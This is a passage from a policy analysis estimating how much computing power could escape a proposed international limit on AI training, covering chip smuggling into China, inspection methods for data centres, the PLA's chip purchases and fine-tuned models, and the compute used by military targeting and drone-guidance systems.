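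American export controls have in effect tested chip tracking for several years, without the inspectors that a treaty would provide. *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Court cases and press investigations account for almost 300,000, although most of those allegations remain unproven. The rest depends on Epoch AI's guess that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, with a median of 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion. A separate estimate, based on the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their orders, gives a similar total, which makes the figure somewhat more credible.

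Dealers in China sell these chips openly, often a few hundred at a time, and Chinese law does not forbid the trade, so the chips are not necessarily in secret sites. If the Chinese government joined an agreement, it could order the owners to declare them. But the smuggling does show how large an error in sales records can be. Even the low estimate is enough chips to fill almost three sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

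The errors may also be deliberate. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) carries a report that China's Ministry of State Security set up a working group, under its own chief, to help companies obtain and smuggle advanced chips. Outsiders can detect some smuggling by comparing two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the largest American smuggling case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But customs records would not reveal chips that never crossed a border, or a state that falsified its own entries.

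The most detailed estimate of how much compute a determined state could hide is from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. A reader's comment on the follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, quotes the key estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and both sides were competent, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% interval) "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. The median is so high because *Plan A* projects far more chips by 2029. Applied to today's 20.2 million, the percentages would mean roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips.

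Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the same estimate in reverse, saying that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. This figure is close to the pessimistic end of a range that the team chose by judgement rather than measurement, and the follow-up post says that team members had different intuitions about it. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that states could declare. That may well be true, but it depends on states declaring them.

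The AI Futures Project can tolerate a hidden 1.5% because it mainly worries about a secret project overtaking the monitored ones, and it calculates that a project of that size would need more than a decade to become decisive. MIRI's fixed limit leaves no such margin, since even the smallest hidden share in the estimate, 0.1% of today's chips, could do a 10^24 run in about 14 hours.

### A declared commercial data centre

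A state that already has large data centres does not need a secret one. Under the previous section's assumptions, a million H100-equivalents do 10^24 FLOP in about 17 minutes. Commercial sites have reached this scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest data centre, with 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment. By November, New Carlisle had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

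Power is a poor guide to computing capacity, however, since Colossus 2 still has about twice as many H100-equivalents as New Carlisle. Ten megawatts supports about 5,000 H100-equivalents with Horinger's chips and about 16,000 at the efficiency of Colossus 2. As chips improve, a secret site can hold more computing while staying below the level at which satellites reliably detect a building.

Nobody would give a whole data centre to a banned run for 17 minutes when 32 of its million chips could do the same work over a year. A cloud company's demand varies by far more than 32 chips between weekdays and weekends, and more than 32 chips in a million are likely to be broken at any time. No satellite image, electricity bill or national total would reveal the run.

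Outsiders do not know even roughly how the largest companies divide their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Google does not publish how it shares its computing capacity between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products, even though it publishes accounts and takes questions from investors. The difference, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could do a 10^26 FLOP run, a hundred times MIRI's limit, in 19 hours.

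Outsiders could not identify a training run from the total amount of computing, even if they knew it exactly, because an intelligence service can use as much by running a model over a large archive. Inspectors therefore have to look at what the chips are doing.

### Telling training from other work

Training and running a model leave different traces inside a data centre. During training, groups of chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one full set of corrections takes about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while an answer of 1,000 tokens takes a few kilobytes. The distinction is less clear for reinforcement learning, because the chips also spend much of their time producing answers.

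In Scher and Thiergart's basic method, the data centre logs what each chip did and when, inspectors verify as much of the log as they can, and the operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a banned run. A 10^24 run takes about 281,000 chip-hours. A site with a million chips has 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to verify all but 0.003% of them to rule out such a run. To rule out a 10^26 run, they could leave a hundred times as many unverified.

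An operator can write false entries in a log, so inspectors would repeat some of the work. They would choose logged jobs at random, run them again on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. If a fraction f of the entries is false, the chance that n random samples include at least one false entry is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The table applies this to a year's log from a site with a million chips. It assumes that each sample is one chip-hour and that inspectors can rerun it without rerunning the rest of the job.

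| Size of the banned run | Share of the year's chip-hours | Samples for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.0032% | 93,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.032% | 9,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.32% | 930 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.2% | 92 |

Inspectors could re-run even 93,000 samples, since eleven chips could repeat that much work in a year. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If one honest sample in a thousand failed to match its log, because of a fault or a rounding difference, inspectors looking for a 10^24 run would get about 93 false alarms for every three real discrepancies. For a 10^26 run, they would get about one for every three. Re-running work therefore suits the higher limits much better, unless honest work matches its logs almost perfectly. Scher and Thiergart also call providing computers that both sides trust "a tall order", because the work may contain company or state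 secrets.

Power meters can also check the log by showing whether chips the operator has listed as idle are drawing current. Recognising the type of work from power use alone is harder, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be reliable against a state trying to disguise the work. They think temporary access to the operator's code would help, because inspectors could then record what known jobs look like on the same machines.

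They are more hopeful about restricting the network. Inspectors could allow fast communication within a group of 128 chips but give the group only a slow connection to everything else, enough for text but not for the corrections that training requires. The group could then serve customers but could not usefully join a larger training run. This needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. Working alone, 128 H100s would take 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but they would reach 10^24 in about 91 days, so the restriction would not enforce MIRI's limit unless the groups were much smaller.

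*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Devices on the cables would compute a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data changes. Inspectors would keep only the hashes, but they could later demand the original data behind any of them, have a secure facility check it, and use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. The goal is to make it infeasible to send the results of a secret run out through the cables without leaving a record, not to prevent the run itself.

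Most of this equipment does not exist yet in a form that would withstand a hostile government. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research. One of the more promising is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which would save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors. Its case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology in *Plan A* would take one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, less than the $35 billion that New Carlisle alone cost.

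Until then, inspectors would have to rely on access to the building, cameras, the power to count chips and the right to ask questions. Koopmanschap and Barten add that, as a last resort, the operator could switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot establish, and the inspectors could check that they stay off. That would work at any training limit, but the owner would lose money for every hour the chips were off, and a government would have to let foreign officials decide when its data centres may run.

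## The Chinese military's purchases and fine-tuned models

A military can adopt AI without a large training run by running or adapting a model that someone else has trained. The best public evidence of how much computing this takes comes from China. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) openly advertises many of its AI purchases, sometimes naming the chips and models it wants, and researchers at its institutes publish papers about the models they have adapted.

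### ChatBIT

The best known of these models is ChatBIT, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) described in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*. Two of the six authors worked at institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The output of general models contained too many false statements to be useful for analysing intelligence from public sources, and the team hoped that specialist data would help. They collected about 100,000 military dialogue records from the internet and used them to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, which Meta lets anyone download. A Reuters story in The Japan Times (2024) drew wide attention to the work that November.

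Meta had already done nearly all of the computing behind ChatBIT. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports that Meta trained the base model on a trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. (Reuters identified the base as the later Llama 2, which Meta trained on about twice as much text.) If ChatBIT's dialogue records averaged 500 tokens, fine-tuning took about 3.9 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1/20,000 of Meta's total. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed would finish that in under three hours. If the records were twice as long and the team trained on them three times, it would take about 16 hours.

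The finished model was probably not very impressive. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot also built on Llama, using standard scores that count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher. A model trained on military dialogues should write answers that look more like military dialogues, so the higher scores are weak evidence that it would help an intelligence officer. Cheung is more impressed, and mentions a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna got wrong.

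Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised, according to Voice of Nigeria's *Chinese Researchers Develop Military AI Model Using Meta's Llama*. The company had no way to enforce this once the researchers had downloaded the model. The same article contrasts ChatBIT's 100,000 records with the trillions of tokens used to train other models. Training on so little data required little compute, and the data was enough because Meta had already trained Llama on trillions of tokens.

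Other Chinese defence researchers adapted Llama at about the same time. Cheung describes a team at the state aircraft manufacturer AVIC that used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, which improved simulation results by 25% to 31%. Cheung also describes a team at the arms manufacturer NORINCO that used the 70-billion-parameter version to control simulated troops.

### Fine-tuning a larger model

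The earlier example of fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens could easily be a military job. A military staff might have that much text, roughly the length of 750 books, in its own manuals, reports and exercise records. The job takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40% of peak speed would finish in about 29 hours. To reach the post-training limit in MIRI's draft treaty (10^23 FLOP), the staff would need about 2,400 times as much text, or 1.8 million books, and it is hard to see where a military would find that much specialist material. Reinforcement learning could reach the limit more easily because the model generates its own training text. At about 10 operations per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model would reach it after generating 143 billion tokens.

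Memory is a tighter constraint than speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the job above would not fit on one chip in its simplest form. Ordinary fine-tuning also stores a correction and some running averages for every parameter. Engineers commonly allow 16 bytes per parameter in total, or 1,120 gigabytes for this model, which would nearly fill sixteen H100s.

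Engineers can reduce the memory that fine-tuning requires. Cheung describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as crucial to Chinese military work with Llama. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, which avoids most of the extra storage. Developers can also store each parameter with fewer bits (quantisation). At four bits each, 70 billion parameters take 35 gigabytes, and fine-tuning can fit on a single H100. A military therefore needs between one and sixteen chips to fine-tune such a model, depending on the method.

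### What the tenders ask for

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied the PLA's tenders for several years. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analyzes more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to select the requests from a larger collection, translated them with the model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals. The requests range from translating Ukrainian documents to predicting political unrest and generating deepfakes, but none is for a major weapons system. Most have small budgets, and many give the supplier only three to six months, which the researchers take as a sign of experimentation.

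*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published by McFaul and Bresnick in April 2026, describes a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025. The laboratory wanted to use them with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics (presumably how equipment looks to radar and heat sensors).

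Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster that could go undeclared under MIRI's draft. This must be a coincidence, since MIRI published the draft six months later and sixteen chips are two standard servers. But an ordinary order from a military laboratory can therefore fall just inside the exemption. Running all year at 40% of peak speed, those chips could repeat the 70-billion-parameter job above almost 5,000 times.

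Running a large model takes even less hardware. In three requests, the PLA sought at least eight of Nvidia's H20 chips for a system that could run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, according to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Eight of the original version have 768 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold R1 at one byte per parameter, which is probably why the PLA wanted at least eight. Together they are only about as fast as 1.2 H100s.

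WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, has collected the most records that mention particular chips. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a specific AI chip. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, and the H100 appears in 58. The A800 and H800, versions that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, appear in 70 and 17 records respectively. The buyers include the Rocket Force, the Air Force and the Cyberspace Force.

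The National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, awarded by far the largest contract, worth about $55 million, for a cluster of 474 nodes, or servers. WireScreen gives no chip count, and the price may cover storage, networking and other equipment, so the cluster's computing capacity is unknown. MIRI's draft would probably require its owner to declare it. Even so, Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle cost more than 600 times as much.

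More recent purchases are small. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group in Washington, counted at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which works on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s for about $123,000, according to Baptista's (2026) Reuters report, *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The chips were for its management school, and universities with military ties also do a lot of non-military work.

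Not all the chips are for AI. The same university bought time on at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, according to Baptista. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) describes a cyber unit in Beijing that asked for four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program, and reports that some of the other buyers simulate nuclear explosions. A complete list of the PLA's chips would therefore overstate the hardware it uses for AI.

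### Rented computing

Some military buyers rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a framework contract worth 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, to Paratera, a commercial seller of computing time. WireScreen points out that the chips stay in a civilian data centre while the military submits computing jobs to them, so customs officers have no shipment to intercept.

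The 20 million yuan contract is small enough to attract little notice, but it could pay for a training run that the draft treaty would ban. A Chinese university recently paid 10 yuan per chip-hour for Nvidia H800s, according to Baptista. At that price, the contract would buy 2 million chip-hours, or 228 chips for a year. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, so at 40% of peak the chips would perform about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times MIRI's limit for a training run. The PLA may have paid more per hour or rented slower chips, and a framework contract usually sets a ceiling that the buyer need not reach. There is also no sign that the Joint Logistics Support Force wanted to train a large model.

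Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school rented on a smaller scale. In January 2026 it awarded two seven-month contracts, each for about 441,000 yuan, for access to servers with eight H200s, to be used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Baptista does not specify how many servers each contract covered, but one server would cost about 11 yuan per chip-hour, close to the H800 price, so one server per contract is a reasonable guess. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so each server could do about 6 × 10^22 FLOP over the seven months, or 60% of MIRI's post-training limit.

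That estimate assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed. Under MIRI's more optimistic assumptions (8-bit numbers and 50%), eight chips would pass the limit in 146 days, well before the contract ended. They would have to work on one model the whole time, which is unlikely for a university department with several projects. But the draft would let someone keep twice as many chips without declaring them.

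Other rental records are harder to interpret. In July 2024 a PLA unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s, according to McFaul and Bresnick. A core-hour normally means an hour on one core of an ordinary processor, so converting the total into H100-hours requires knowing how much of the work would run on the Nvidia chips.

Renting is a bigger problem for export controls than it would be for a treaty. Export officials can act when a chip crosses a border, and the American rules for H200 sales to China also require safeguards against remote use by blacklisted organisations. Under MIRI's draft treaty, any data centre large enough to rent out hundreds of chips would have to be declared and monitored, so inspectors would have some chance of seeing the job itself, which they would not have with an undeclared eight-chip server.

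### How much to trust the records

A tender shows what somebody wanted to buy. The records that WireScreen examined include suppliers' agreements to deliver chips but, as The New York Times notes, no confirmation that they did. John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's report, nevertheless told the paper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The records don't support so strong a claim. Costello himself describes failed tenders, and says the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a major military buyer, had to relist some of its bids after the export controls of 2022 and 2023. Relisting can cause one need to be counted more than once.

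A signed contract is better evidence of a purchase than a request is, because Chinese law requires public purchasing agencies to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, according to Baptista. Some of the chips may have been in China before the United States restricted them. Reuters found mentions of Nvidia chips in PLA papers and patents but could not tell when the chips had left the United States.

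The records probably also miss a great deal. Probasco and colleagues had only unclassified documents, and they think the PLA publishes purchase requests partly to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional defence industry. Those suppliers are more likely to get small, experimental jobs. The small budgets in the CSET study may therefore reflect which purchases the PLA advertises more than how much it spends. Many of the documents have since disappeared from the internet, and the researchers withhold the individual references because they are sensitive, so the findings are hard for others to check.

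Most of those who publish on this subject have a stake in it. WireScreen sells the kind of data its report is based on, Nvidia sells the chips, and the CSET researchers argue for tighter export controls. But WireScreen and CSET agree with C4ADS and Reuters, which did their own reviews of the records, that military-linked buyers keep asking for restricted chips. Nobody has a good estimate of the total, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents do not let them assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips.

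### Nvidia's argument and CSET's reply

Nvidia regards the purchases as trivial. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than the tenders ask for, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs "with millions to spare". In a statement to The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, the company dismissed the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip that Nvidia makes.)

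"A few dozen" is probably too low. An earlier CSET study of 24 PLA and defence-industry contracts from 2020 found 97 identifiable AI chips, an average of four per contract. If each of the 322 mentions of A100s, A800s, H100s and H800s in WireScreen's records represented four chips, the total would be about 1,300. This estimate is very rough because some records may name two models and some orders surely failed, while the 474-node cluster alone could add many more chips. But the estimate would have to be far too low for the true total to reach 100,000, so Nvidia is right that the published purchases are small compared with a leading company's training cluster.

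The company is probably also right that China could fill these orders with its own chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger alone has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 5,000 times as many as the PLA laboratory requested. China Daily, a state newspaper, reports that Sugon, another Chinese company, has a cluster of 60,000 AI processors for scientific work in Zhengzhou. The military also buys Chinese hardware. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes a private company, 100 Trust, that builds its systems mainly around Huawei's chips and appears to have won defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. CSET found, though, that almost all the chips in the 2020 contracts were American designs.

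The claim of "millions to spare" is harder to believe. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, calls the shortage of chips the most significant threat to China's plan to lead the world in AI. He cites reports that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, providing less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. The New York Times, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei is expected to make millions of chips in total. But either number would cover the published tenders many times over, and a government short of chips can still supply its military first.

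CSET replies that the PLA also benefits from chips it never buys. McFaul and Bresnick found tenders for systems that use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and they note that DeepSeek and many of the other developers trained their models on American chips. The Jamestown Foundation independently found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, reports that John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, accused Nvidia of giving DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used.

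The arithmetic supports CSET on this point. The table assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed, and 50 million tokens of fine-tuning data for ChatBIT:

| Job | Who does the computing | FLOP | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning ChatBIT | Zhang and colleagues | 3.9 × 10^18 | 10 minutes |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model | A military staff | 4.2 × 10^19 | 1.8 hours |
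| Training ChatBIT's base model | Meta | 7.8 × 10^22 | 143 days |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3 × 10^24 | 15 years |

DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, so a unit that runs R1 on eight H20s benefits from all the computing in the last row. The unit would need about 200 years to do that computing itself on the same eight chips. Nvidia's figure of 100,000 chips is a sensible yardstick for a company that wants to train the next leading model, but a poor guide to what a military needs to use the current one.

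Nvidia has a good answer, on the public evidence, to the charge that the PLA depends on buying its chips. But its statements to the two publications do not address CSET's stronger claim, which is about the models. An outsider who wants to infer military activity from computing capacity has to accept both points. The military's own share might be sixteen chips in a country with roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, or one part in 125,000. The large training run that made those chips useful took place at a civilian company, for civilian customers, and any honest declaration would list it as civilian.

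CSET's policy conclusion is less secure. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's civilian developers by restricting their chips would ultimately slow the PLA too. This is plausible for future models. Developers trained more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware, according to an Epoch AI finding cited by The Wire China. But the dependence is weakening, and Bresnick notes that China's Zhipu recently released a model trained on domestic chips. The PLA could also go back to foreign models, as the ChatBIT team did. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s may already have been doing so, since "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output.

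A military with access to a good model may still use it poorly. The Jamestown Foundation quotes PLA researchers who worry that DeepSeek's models respond unevenly over unreliable networks and sometimes assign targets too aggressively. Fixing these faults would take testing, better data and perhaps more fine-tuning, none of which requires a large cluster.

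## Targeting software and self-guiding drones

Militaries already use AI in combat to choose targets and to steer drones into them. The best-documented systems are the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and the guidance modules on Ukrainian attack drones. None of the three militaries has published how many chips its system uses, but we can roughly estimate the number from what each system does.

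### Training and running an image detector

Maven and the drones both depend on image detectors, which are neural networks that draw a box around each object in a picture and give it a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score. Ukrainian developers often use free detectors such as YOLOv8, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

Suppose that a detector takes 100 billion operations to process one image, which is about right for the middle sizes of YOLOv8. Training triples that, because of the backward pass. If a developer has 100,000 labelled images and goes through them 300 times, the total is

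100,000 images × 300 passes × 3 × 10^11 FLOP = 9 × 10^18 FLOP

One H100 at 40% of peak speed would finish the training run in a little over six hours. The run would cost about $9 at the price a Chinese university paid for similar chips. It would use about 1/110,000 of the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run. Small networks often use a chip less efficiently than language models do, so the run might take a day. A developer might train 100 versions before finding a good one. Together, they would use less than a tenth of the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft starts to require permission.

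The labelling takes far more effort. At one minute per image, 100,000 images would occupy one person for about 42 working weeks. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine's defence ministry had too few people for this and relied on volunteers and private companies. The ministry's team also found that several small models, each trained for one type of footage, were much more accurate than one comprehensive model. That gives developers little reason to train anything larger.

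### Maven Smart System

Maven, which the American company Palantir supplies, combines data from many military systems and speeds up the selection of targets. It grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The Marine Corps widened its access to Maven on 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

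Searching images for targets takes few chips. At 40% of peak speed, one H100 could run the detector above on about 4,000 images a second, so eight could check every frame from 1,000 drone cameras. If the operator cut each high-definition frame into five pieces to keep small objects visible, the job would take about 40 H100s. A single H100 could search satellite pictures of the whole of Iran, with 50-centimetre pixels, in a little over an hour. A real system would run several detectors and look at the same ground repeatedly, so it could easily need ten times as much computing as these figures imply. Maven also does much besides searching images, and its users may consult language models, which can take far more computing (the next section estimates how much).

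Maven's budget gives a looser limit on its compute. Last year the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion. At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, $1 billion would buy 20,000 H100-equivalents. The contract probably pays for far fewer, because much of the money must go on software and staff. However, the Pentagon could be buying computing for Maven under other contracts.

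Pentagon officials say they are short of computing power. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, called it "one of our biggest challenges" at the conference Harper covered. The department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and Mazol wants Congress to fund government-owned ones under a programme called AI Arsenal, along with computers in containers near the front. This is some evidence against the low estimates, but Mazol was speaking about the whole department and asking for money. A military can also be short of secure chips while needing only a small fraction of its country's total. If Congress funds the programme, outsiders will see some new data centres but will not be able to tell how much of their capacity is used for targeting.

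### Lavender

Lavender is targeting software that rates people instead of searching images. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

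Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that the software uses positive unlabelled learning. Developers give the algorithm a list of people the army suspects and a much larger set of people whose status is unknown. The algorithm finds characteristics that the suspects share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. A book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, describes a similar "target machine" and lists characteristics such as frequently changing phones or addresses and being in a chat group with a known militant.

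The book mentions "hundreds and thousands" of characteristics. A table with 1,000 numbers for each of 2.3 million people takes up about 9 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Even a neural network with 10 million parameters, which is large for this kind of data, would take about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP to train with 100 passes through the table. One H100 would do that in 35 seconds and then score the whole population in about a tenth of a second. One officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds checking each target. At that rate, checking 37,000 people would take 206 hours, far longer than the computation.

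Turning intercepted calls and photographs into entries in the table probably takes most of the computing. But that work is part of general surveillance, and an intelligence service would do much of it anyway.

Human Rights Watch inferred how the tool works mainly from a 2023 presentation by a Unit 8200 officer and could not examine the software. The army has called the tool a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, which would need even less computing.

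The army's overall rate of attack was similar to Maven's. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the army's own count of 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. The 35-day total was more than twice that of the entire 51-day war of 2014. The article fiercely criticises the army's conduct, and the count covers all targets, including buildings that a separate system, the Gospel, helped to select. Still, the count suggests that an army can greatly increase its number of targets without a large data centre.

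### Guidance modules in Ukraine

Russian jamming often cuts the radio link to a Ukrainian attack drone shortly before it hits. A guidance module solves this by steering the drone for the last part of the flight. The pilot picks an object on the screen, and the software tracks it from frame to frame and keeps the drone flying towards it if the link fails. The TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, works over the final 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. Janes describes a competing product, Skynode S, that works similarly.

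The Fourth Law's modules cost roughly $70 according to the Kyiv Independent, a little less than UAS Vision's figure. A complete drone with a TFL-1 costs 18,500 hryvnias, or about $450, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025).

More expensive drones carry better computers. CSIS reports that the Vector, a German-designed reconnaissance drone of which Ukraine has more than 500, uses Nvidia's Jetson Orin. Nvidia priced the smallest Orin kit at $249 in December 2024. It draws at most 25 watts and can do up to 67 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Running the 100-billion-operation detector on 30 frames a second takes 3 trillion operations a second, so even the smallest kit has far more capacity than the detector needs. A $70 module must use a cheaper chip, but the smallest version of YOLOv8 needs only about a tenth as many operations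 as that detector. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 450 metres in about 16 seconds. Even with the larger detector, guiding it over that distance takes no more computing than an H100 does in an eighth of a second.

These modules have gone from rare to ordinary in about two years. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5% of the roughly 2 million it built that year. By late 2025 the Kyiv Independent was calling this kind of guidance "fairly standard". The Fourth Law says it designed the TFL-1 so that hundreds of thousands could be made each month (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*). DroneXL reported in July 2026 that the Kolibri, a certified drone from one of Ukraine's largest manufacturers, now included the module.

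CSIS found that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so an attack takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, reports a similar rise, from 20% to 80%, based on preliminary results from one brigade. Most of these numbers come from people who make or use the drones. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI. But even half the claimed improvement would be a large military gain from a part that costs $70.

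Some of Ukraine's work is still short of computing power. The defence ministry's system for studying recorded drone footage uses automatic detection only on the hardest videos, because detection takes so much processing. Forty H100s for 1,000 video feeds would be a small purchase for a technology company but substantial for a ministry at war. A country can therefore be short of chips for military AI and still use too few for a rival to notice.

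### Autonomy that needs large clusters

Self-driving cars are the clearest example of autonomy that requires a lot of compute. Tesla told shareholders in mid-2025 that its training cluster in Texas had the capacity of 67,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that cluster could perform 10^24 FLOP in about ten hours. If a military needed comparable resources to build an autonomous weapon, its cluster would be visible in satellite imagery.

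Andriy Chulyk, whose company Sine Engineering makes drone guidance equipment, told the Kyiv Independent that it is not pursuing full autonomy because Tesla has spent ten years and "colossal resources" without making a product that people can fully trust. But an attack drone doesn't need to be as reliable as a car that must drive safely among pedestrians for years, since it flies once and its users accept that a quarter of such drones will miss. A military that wanted its drones to tell soldiers from civilians reliably would face a problem more like Tesla's.

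Newer designs may also need more computing than an image detector. Vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, can follow an instruction such as "find the truck with the antenna". OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model for controlling robot arms that academic researchers published in 2024, took about 21,500 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. That is roughly 10^22 FLOP, about a thousand times as much as the detector, but sixteen H100s could still do the training in about 18 days. The researchers started from an existing model, as the ChatBIT team did. Running such a model on a drone is harder, because each decision takes around 40 times as many operations as the detector needs for one image.

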